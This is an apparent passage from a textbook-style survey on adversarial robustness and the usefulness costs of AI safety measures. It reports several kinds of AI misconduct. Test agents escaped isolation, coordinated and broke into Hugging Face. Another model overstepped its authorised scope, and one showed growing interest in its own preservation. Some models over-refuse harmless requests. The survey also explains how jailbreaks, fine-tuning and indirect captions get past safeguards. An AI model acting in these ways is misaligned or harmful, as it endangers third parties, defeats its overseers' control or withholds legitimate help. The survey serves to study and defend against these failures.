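Here $X'$ ranges over the allowed versions of the image $X$. The left-hand term penalises wrong answers and the right-hand term penalises answers that change, so developers can choose how much accuracy to give up by adjusting $1/\lambda$. The right-hand term doesn't depend on the correct label $Y$, so developers can compute it for unlabelled images. But it also discourages the model from changing a wrong answer, much like the consistency training of Irpan and colleagues.

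Raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5 to 50.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.3 to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same change increased accuracy under attack from 91.1 to 95.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point, perhaps because digits are easier to classify and the model has less need for fragile cues.

Later methods have improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a method called DALE exceeded 85% ordinary accuracy and 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, higher on both measures than any other method compared. Stricter settings still increased robustness but reduced ordinary accuracy.

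Papers on robust training usually report the robust model's ordinary accuracy, but rarely what a similar model would have achieved without robust training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this comparison for 184 of the 186 robust classifiers on a public leaderboard. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the 8-step limit, 8.5 on ImageNet (1,000 categories) and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 (100 categories). About half of the comparisons used an ordinary model of similar design because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points, but this is based on ten models. The ImageNet gap may be an underestimate because the ordinary models there were trained with an older recipe that newer ones improve on.

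The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 75.3% under attack. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of ordinary images correctly. Whether the six-point loss in accuracy is acceptable depends on whether anyone is likely to attack the classifier. The loss would be hard to justify for an X-ray machine that only hospital staff can use.

### Guarantees, and the noise they require

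A robust accuracy of 75% only means that known attacks failed on 75% of the images, and a better attack could lower it. Certification avoids this uncertainty. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works with any classifier $f$, including a very large network. They build a smoothed classifier $g$, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

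$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the next with probability $p_B$, then no change smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies "pneumonia" and 10% "no pneumonia". Then $R$ is 0.64. If the split is 99 to 1, $R$ rises to 1.16. Intuitively, the noise is much larger than the adversary's change and drowns it out.

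More noise allows a larger radius but also hides details that the classifier needs, so accuracy falls. The ImageNet results show how expensive this was:

| Radius | Images with a correct, guaranteed answer | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows changing one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each. An ImageNet picture has tens of thousands of pixels, so these guarantees cover only slight changes.

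The computer also has to estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a sample of noisy copies, which makes each answer slower and means that the guarantee holds with very high probability instead of certainty. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the theorem only ensures that the answer won't change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) covers later versions that certify differently shaped sets of changes, as well as several negative results about smoothing.

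### Why text has no obvious perturbation set

Robust training and certification both start from a set of allowed changes. For images, the set is easy to define because pixel values vary by degrees, and a slightly altered picture of a diseased lung is still a picture of a diseased lung. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording may preserve it. The number of altered words is therefore a poor guide to whether the right answer stays the same.

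In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) explain why robust training fails for language models. A safety policy can help decide whether the model should refuse a particular prompt, but there is no efficient way to explore all such prompts in advance. The team compares the result to whack-a-mole, because developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find others.

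They also quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said in 2024 that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". This seems too harsh about image classifiers, whose best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46% to 75% since 2017. The newer figure comes from a standardised set of attacks. Carlini's remark is fairer about language models, for which researchers can't agree on the set $\mathcal{S}$.

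### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Without a perturbation set, developers rely on safety training. They teach a model to refuse harmful requests and hope that it will also refuse those it hasn't seen. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, asked why it often doesn't. A successful attack on the X-ray classifier makes it worse at its job, whereas a jailbreak gets a chatbot to use an ability it already has. An explanation of jailbreaks therefore has to show why the model keeps that ability under conditions where it stops refusing.

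One cause is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. It can do all three at once with most prompts, but some prompts make refusal conflict with the other objectives, and training doesn't ensure that the model refuses. As a check, Wei and colleagues removed the conflict from such prompts while keeping their general form, and the harmful answers disappeared.

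The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can carry out kinds of requests that never appeared in the safety data. This distribution shift impairs the model's ability to refuse such requests more than its ability to answer them.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design new attacks on models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested, including all 32 in a set based on the developers' own safety tests. The researchers counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success without checking its accuracy, so the rates are a better measure of how often the models failed to refuse than of how often they gave usable harmful information.

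The two causes call for different remedies. More varied safety data should reduce mismatched generalisation, but it won't by itself determine which objective should take priority when they conflict. Wei and colleagues also argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise an attacker can use abilities of the model that a simpler safeguard lacks.

### Safety that stops after a few words

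*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, before and after safety training. The weakness it found was that training greatly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens in an answer but changed those of later tokens much less. About 96% of the trained models' answers to harmful requests opened with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot".

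The chance of a harmful answer is roughly the chance $a$ that the answer opens without a refusal, multiplied by the chance $b$ that it then becomes harmful. Suppose safety training lowers $a$ from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves $b$ at 0.8. The chance of harm falls from 72% to 0.08%, and the model does very well in tests. But if anything makes the answer open without a refusal, the chance of harm is 80%.

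The stock phrases have so much influence because a text that opens with a refusal usually goes on refusing. Qi and colleagues showed this with the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training. It answered 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when they started its answers with an apology and a refusal.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally begin a harmful explanation and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never continues a harmful answer, so it receives almost no penalty for doing so.

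To fix this, the team deliberately wrote such unnatural examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama 2 to produce the refusal. In half of the cases the refusal came at the start, and in the other half after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless requests with its own earlier answers.

The success rate of attacks that exploit the opening of an answer fell from between 42 and 57% to between 3 and 5%. For a second family of attacks, it fell from 37 to 18% on one test set and from 66 to 19% on another. For a third family, it fell from 55 to 11% on one test set and from 84 to 1% on another. General helpfulness fell only slightly, with judges preferring the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

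Researchers have since found other ways to extend safety further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe words at each position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its staged training method averaged 9.0 on this measure, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful answer gets longer, the harm becomes easier to detect from the model's internal activity, especially at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Inserting such a marker partway through an answer therefore gives a safeguard a chance to detect the harm and stop it.

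### Loss of safety after fine-tuning

If safety depends mostly on the first few words of a response, a small amount of further training can remove it. The model goes back to answering requests it had learned to refuse, which is a simpler problem than emergent misalignment, where bad behaviour appears on new subjects. This can happen by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise conversations, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%.

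They reduced the damage by protecting the first five tokens during fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token in an example answer has the same weight. They gave the token at position $t$ the weight

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{aligned}})^{\beta_t}}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model now gives to this token and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the probability it gave before fine-tuning. The weight begins at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it used to be. $\beta_t$ controls how quickly this happens. The team set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, its weight is about 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. Fine-tuning can therefore change the substance of the answers while changing the openings much less.

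The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.5% for Llama 2 and 1.8% for Gemma.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, protected | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
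| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Training on harmless data seriously weakened Llama 2's refusals but hardly affected Gemma's. A hospital that adapts a chatbot to its own records therefore can't predict the effect from results on a different model and should test the refusals again. With the protection, Llama 2 learned mathematics less well, answering 37.4% of questions correctly instead of 41.7%, but the other scores changed by less than two points.

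The method suits companies that fine-tune models for customers, because they control the training. It does not protect against someone who downloads an open model and trains it in the ordinary way.

### Filters that cost less

Developers can also put filters around a model without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes filters trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. The filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

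Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt this system in three steps:

1. They replaced the separate filters for questions and answers with one that reads each answer together with its question. It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair.
2. They put a smaller filter in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. Together with newer models and better engineering, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper than in step 1.
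3. They added linear probes, very simple classifiers that read the internal activity of the chatbot itself. The chatbot has to compute this activity anyway, so the probes cost almost nothing.

The finished system used about one-fortieth of the compute of the version in step 1 and flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. None of their strategies got answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the detail that an unprotected model would give.

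Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the evidence for some of the steps is thin. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old filters and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the filter from step 1. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. Experts outside the main test programme also found universal jailbreaks for the system from step 2, although doing so took a lot of effort and automated tools.

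The refusal rate is also low partly because very few ordinary users ask anything that resembles a question about nerve agents. A hospital that wanted a filter for dangerous doses of medicine would face many more borderline questions, and would probably have to accept more refusals or more mistakes.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Making models larger has improved most of their abilities, but it hasn't reliably made them robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested several families of models on classification tasks and found that, without safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to attack. Larger models needed fewer examples for robust training but more computation overall. In these tests, extra computation helped attackers more than defenders at every size, but the trend suggested that defenders might gain the advantage if models and robust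 training both kept growing.

Image classifiers offer some support for this. Zaremba and colleagues describe a 2024 project that trained a model with a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The model classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and 71% under attack. The ImageNet models in Bunzel's collection averaged 73.1% and 46.7%. When developers know which changes to train against, scale can evidently reduce the accuracy lost in making a model robust, though this takes a great deal of computation.

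A more recent approach is to let reasoning models write out more intermediate steps before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against any of the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, the success rate of attacks usually fell as the models reasoned for longer, in many cases to nearly zero. Longer reasoning adds computing time to every answer, but unlike robust training, it also tends to improve ordinary performance.

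For requests where people disagree about what counts as harmful, the success rate of some attacks stayed high however long the models reasoned, because attackers found wordings for which an answer didn't clearly break the rules. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the rule itself. A hospital could expect it to help more with "never change a prescription" than with "be careful when discussing strong medicines".

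Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but only if the attacker can't see the reasoning steps. When the steps were visible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Wu and colleagues warn that hiding the steps may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract them and models that use tools while reasoning can remain vulnerable.

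Reasoning can also go wrong without an attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation with longer reasoning. Longer reasoning is still a useful defence for well-specified tasks, but developers need to test the model at the reasoning length people will use.

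### When failures are actions

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an AI agent can send an email or change a file before anyone has read its output. Zaremba and colleagues compare agents to self-driving cars, which also have to work reliably in the world, but note that cars rarely face adversaries. An agent that browses the web constantly takes in material from strangers, some of whom may want to mislead it. When the team simulated this situation in one test, longer reasoning again lowered the attackers' success rate.

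Agents can also cause trouble when nobody is trying to mislead them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents, which had been taking a test of their hacking skills, had probably carried out the attack (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

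Alignment failed because OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skills and had not asked them to attack another company. Safety failed too, because the break-in affected a company that had no part in the test. Robustness is harder to judge. The agents kept their abilities, so this looks like Mikulik's more dangerous failure, the competent pursuit of an unwanted objective. But they could also communicate when OpenAI meant them to be isolated, and their good behaviour was not robust to that change if they would have kept to the test in isolation. If they would have attacked anyway, the problem was alignment from the start, and better isolation would only have limited the damage.

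The other case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October 2026. OpenAI shelved the release after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Alignment failed at least some of the time, since OpenAI intended the model to stay within that scope. The word "reliably" suggests that the model often did, which would make this partly a failure of robustness. OpenAI could check by comparing the runs in which the model overstepped with those in which it didn't. If the bad runs shared some feature, such as an unusual task or a new tool, then good behaviour failed under changed conditions. If they occurred at random under the same conditions, the model was only partly aligned even without a change in conditions. Safety did not fail for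 the public, because OpenAI held the model back.

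## What safety measures cost in usefulness

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it prevented both misuse and legitimate use by the public. Refusals have the same two effects on a smaller scale, so developers have to decide how many harmless requests they are willing to turn away to stop one harmful request.

### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It refuses 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes. This happens because harmful requests are rare. On a test with 500 requests of each kind, the same filter would refuse 475 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones, and only about 1% of its refusals would be mistakes.

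Such filters typically score each request by how dangerous it looks and refuse everything above a threshold. As a simple model, let the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful requests follow one with the same standard deviation but a higher mean, $d$. The filter in the example then has a $d$ of 3.97 and a threshold of 2.33.

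| Filter | Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, stricter | 1.64 | 990 | 49,950 | 98% |
| Original | 2.33 | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Same classifier, more lenient | 3.09 | 811 | 999 | 55% |
| Better classifier ($d=5$) | 3.09 | 972 | 999 | 51% |

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either the number of harmful requests it misses or the number of harmless ones it refuses, and increases the other. A better classifier separates harmful from harmless requests more widely, so it can stop more harmful requests than the original while refusing a tenth as many harmless ones.

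The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Going from the lenient setting to the original stops 139 more harmful requests but refuses 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 65 for each harmful one stopped. Going from the original to the strict setting refuses about 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. Refusing that many might be reasonable to block instructions for a nerve agent, but it would be absurd to block a rude poem that way.

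### Tests of over-refusal

A chatbot trained to refuse unsafe requests has no easily adjusted threshold, but it also refuses some safe requests and answers some unsafe ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures both errors with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The safe prompts include "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and questions about killing people in video games.

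With its original system prompt (developer instructions placed before every conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that used a violent word in a safe context, such as a game. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% of the safe prompts. Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after an early version of the study and other criticism. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts, but also complied with even the most unsafe ones.

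GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts and complied with one unsafe prompt, so it resembled the better classifier in the table. Most of its mistakes were on prompts about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words.

XSTest soon became easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated harder prompts automatically. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful requests, then reworded each into five that should be safe. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 prompts that are actually harmful.

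Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo went from refusing 57% of the hard safe prompts to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful ones.

A correlation across models doesn't prove that making one model safer must make it less useful. Cui and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding an instruction to be both helpful and safe. The trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering safe ones evidently varies a great deal between models. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the safe ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts and 10% more of the safe ones.

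The hard set consists of prompts that models had refused, so its refusal rates overstate how often models refuse in ordinary use. Some of the refusals may also have been correct. In a check against expert labels, the voting models labeled 16% of harmful prompts as safe, and selecting prompts that other models refuse could make these mislabeled prompts more common in the hard set.

### Refusals in 2026

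Over-refusal rates in recent results vary so much by subject that a single rate is a poor summary of a model's behavior. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.6%, while Mistral Large 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6%. These totals include borderline prompts, but Opus 4.7 also refused 91.7% of the time on the benign ones, though there were only 12 of those, each tried five times. Framing the same prompts differently raised Nova Pro's rate to 86.7%.

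Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 refused none of the 1,490 requests about laboratory protocols in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. The prompts differ too much from those in *RefusalBench* for a comparison of the results to show that Anthropic has relaxed its rules on biology.

Cybersecurity restrictions can interfere with research that has another purpose. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments in text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each refused about 41% of the items, Opus 5 refused 64% and Fable 5 refused 80%. Anthropic's stated reason was nearly always a restriction on cyber content. How many of these refusals were mistakes depends on how dangerous the items were.

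Some refusals are hard to justify. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The order of the options can't make the question more dangerous. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of these questions, so the problem hasn't steadily grown or shrunk with each release.

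### From refusals to safe completions

With a threshold, a model must either answer or refuse each request, even if part of the answer would be harmless. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two requests for the same electrical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. It had learned to judge what the user seemed to intend, and users can easily disguise their intent.

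Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In a fine-tuning stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one grader scores how well the response follows the safety policy ($s$) and another scores how helpful it is ($h$), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

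$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose a patient asks how much of a sedative would be fatal. A full answer might score $h=1$ and $s=0$ (all scores here are invented), for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the risks of overdose, with advice to call a pharmacist, might score $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours the explanation.

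OpenAI describes the aim as maximum helpfulness within the safety policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't strictly enforce that policy. A more detailed answer with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.7$ would earn 0.63, slightly more than the fully compliant explanation. How much this matters depends on how harshly the grader treats small violations.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training, one refusal-trained and one trained for safe completion. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version.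 They found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Graders rated the potential harm of 14.7% of its unsafe biology answers as moderate or high, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the method. All these figures come from OpenAI.

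The gain in helpfulness is less relevant to over-refusal than it seems. In the controlled comparison, it exceeded one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts but was small for harmless and dual-use ones. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and credits safety advice and suitable alternatives, so a polite refusal with suggestions counts as more helpful. Such a refusal is an improvement for a user whose intentions the grader misjudged, but presumably not for one who intended harm.

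Later work offers suggestions without giving up firm refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests, but adjusts the model's internal activity so that the model explains its refusals and offers alternatives.

### The alignment tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with safety. Researchers call the loss of ability from alignment or safety training an alignment tax. It was already a concern for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Preference training had lowered performance on some public language benchmarks. OpenAI's remedy was to keep training on ordinary text at the same time, by adding a term to the preference-training objective:

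$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The term rewards the model $\pi$ for giving a high probability to text $x$ from the pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this reward. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the term's purpose as repairing the benchmark losses. The benefit of alignment was very large compared with those losses. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

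*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a later study of the alignment tax, in which Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, but it still left a slight loss.

Safety training seemed to reduce usefulness much more in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model that had learned to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. One dataset contained a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. They measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

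| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training on short refusals left the model worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason at length. Training on SafeChain harmed its reasoning much less, but the model still gave almost twice as many harmful answers as it had before reasoning training. Huang, Hu and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when developers teach reasoning first and safety afterwards. But they didn't try mixing reasoning examples into the safety training, which InstructGPT's remedy would suggest.

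### Reducing the safety tax

They also found that SafeChain lowered the science score of another model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, by only one point. The drop may have been small because a larger relative of that model wrote the SafeChain data, making the examples closer to how the model already reasoned.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by having a model rewrite safety data in its own words before training on it. They discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and used the original text instead. The 7-billion-parameter model had a reasoning accuracy of 57.8% before safety training. Training on the original short refusals reduced it to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones reduced it to 48.7%. The average safety score was 99.5% with the original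 refusals and 96.3% with the rewritten ones. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from the style of the examples, though the model still lost nine points when trained on the rewritten data.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the short refusals and restricted how training could change the model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$:

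$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ sets its size. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust 25 million numbers, while LoRA with $r=1$ adjusts only 10,000.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA made three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters refuse harmful requests about as reliably as full fine-tuning did, and that a rank of 1 was enough. Reasoning stayed close to its original level, falling slightly in some tests and rising in others. They argue that refusing harmful requests is a simple behaviour that needs only a small change, and that full fine-tuning disturbs much else for no benefit. LoRA was no longer effective when they applied it to a model trained to follow instructions instead of one trained to reason, which fits their theory that complex abilities tolerate small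 changes better. They did not test jailbreaks.

Reasoning benchmarks also can't detect a model that has started to refuse harmless requests. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured both. They trained on safety and reasoning together and checked at each step whether the two conflicted. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves safety would damage reasoning, so the method uses a corrected safety gradient:

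$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-1,2)$, the inner product is −1 and the corrected gradient is $(0,2)$. The correction removes the part of $g_s$ that opposes reasoning and keeps the rest. It prevents damage only to a first approximation, because the gradients change as the model is updated, and small losses can accumulate over many steps.

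After safety training, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while its average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. Sun and colleagues describe this as effectively eliminating the safety tax. The method may have preserved the model's ability to reason, but that doesn't help users when the model refuses their harmless questions. This version's safety scores match those of a version that refused 47.7% of harmless requests in three over-refusal tests, compared with 4.7% before safety training. Extra training on harmless requests lowered the refusal rate to 22.3%, but also lowered the safety score by about three points.

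### Removing a concept from an image model

Developers of image models can also remove an unwanted subject from the model itself, which researchers call concept erasure. The usual method changes which noise a diffusion model removes from a picture. Let $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ be the original model's prediction of that noise for caption $c$, and let $\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)$ be the prediction of the model in training. To erase a concept $c_e$, such as "nudity", developers fine-tune the model to minimise

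$$\big\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c_n)\big\rVert^2$$

where $c_n$ is a neutral caption such as "a photo". The model then treats a request for nudity much like a request for any photo.

Erasing a concept from a model damages other concepts because they share parameters. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) measured this damage in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by generating 200 pictures per concept before and after erasure and scoring how well each matched its caption. Erasing "nudity" harmed pictures of women, men and people in general but hardly affected those of bamboo or garbage trucks. Erasing "garbage truck" harmed pictures of boats, cars and buses.

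Earlier methods tried to limit the damage by training the model to keep its output for a neutral caption. But neutral captions were never among the most affected, so preserving them gave little protection to those that were. Bui and colleagues instead look for the concept $c_a$ that is currently suffering most, and preserve that:

$$\min_{\theta'}\max_{c_a}\Big[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c_n)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_a)-\epsilon_\theta(c_a)\rVert^2\Big]$$

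The left-hand term erases, the right-hand term preserves, and $\lambda$ balances them. This has the same structure as robust training, except that the worst case is a neighbouring concept. Checking every concept at each step would take too long, and an unrestricted search over the model's numerical representations of captions drifted towards plain coloured backgrounds. So the team searched over weighted mixtures of real words and converted the result back into a word.

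They tested the method by erasing five of ten kinds of object at once, then using a classifier to check which objects appeared in new pictures.

| Method | Erased objects that no longer appear | Other objects that still appear |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% |
| Bui and colleagues | 98.6% | 55.2% |

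A better choice of which concepts to preserve recovered part of the loss with almost no reduction in erasure, but the model still failed to draw many objects that were not targeted for erasure. Erasing nudity cut the share of pictures with exposed body parts from 16.7% to 3.6% on 4,703 prompts meant to elicit unsuitable content, and general picture quality was slightly better than with the other erasure methods.

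Erased concepts don't reliably stay erased, because the training objective changes what the model draws for particular captions but doesn't ensure that the model loses the underlying ability. Bui and colleagues note that captions can describe nudity in many indirect ways. They also cite a paper by Yimeng Zhang and others whose title describes safety-trained models as "still easy to generate unsafe images... for now". The Monash group's follow-up, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), cites another paper on circumventing erasure. Erasure therefore protects better against accidental nudity than against someone determined to produce it.

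### Which costs are unavoidable?

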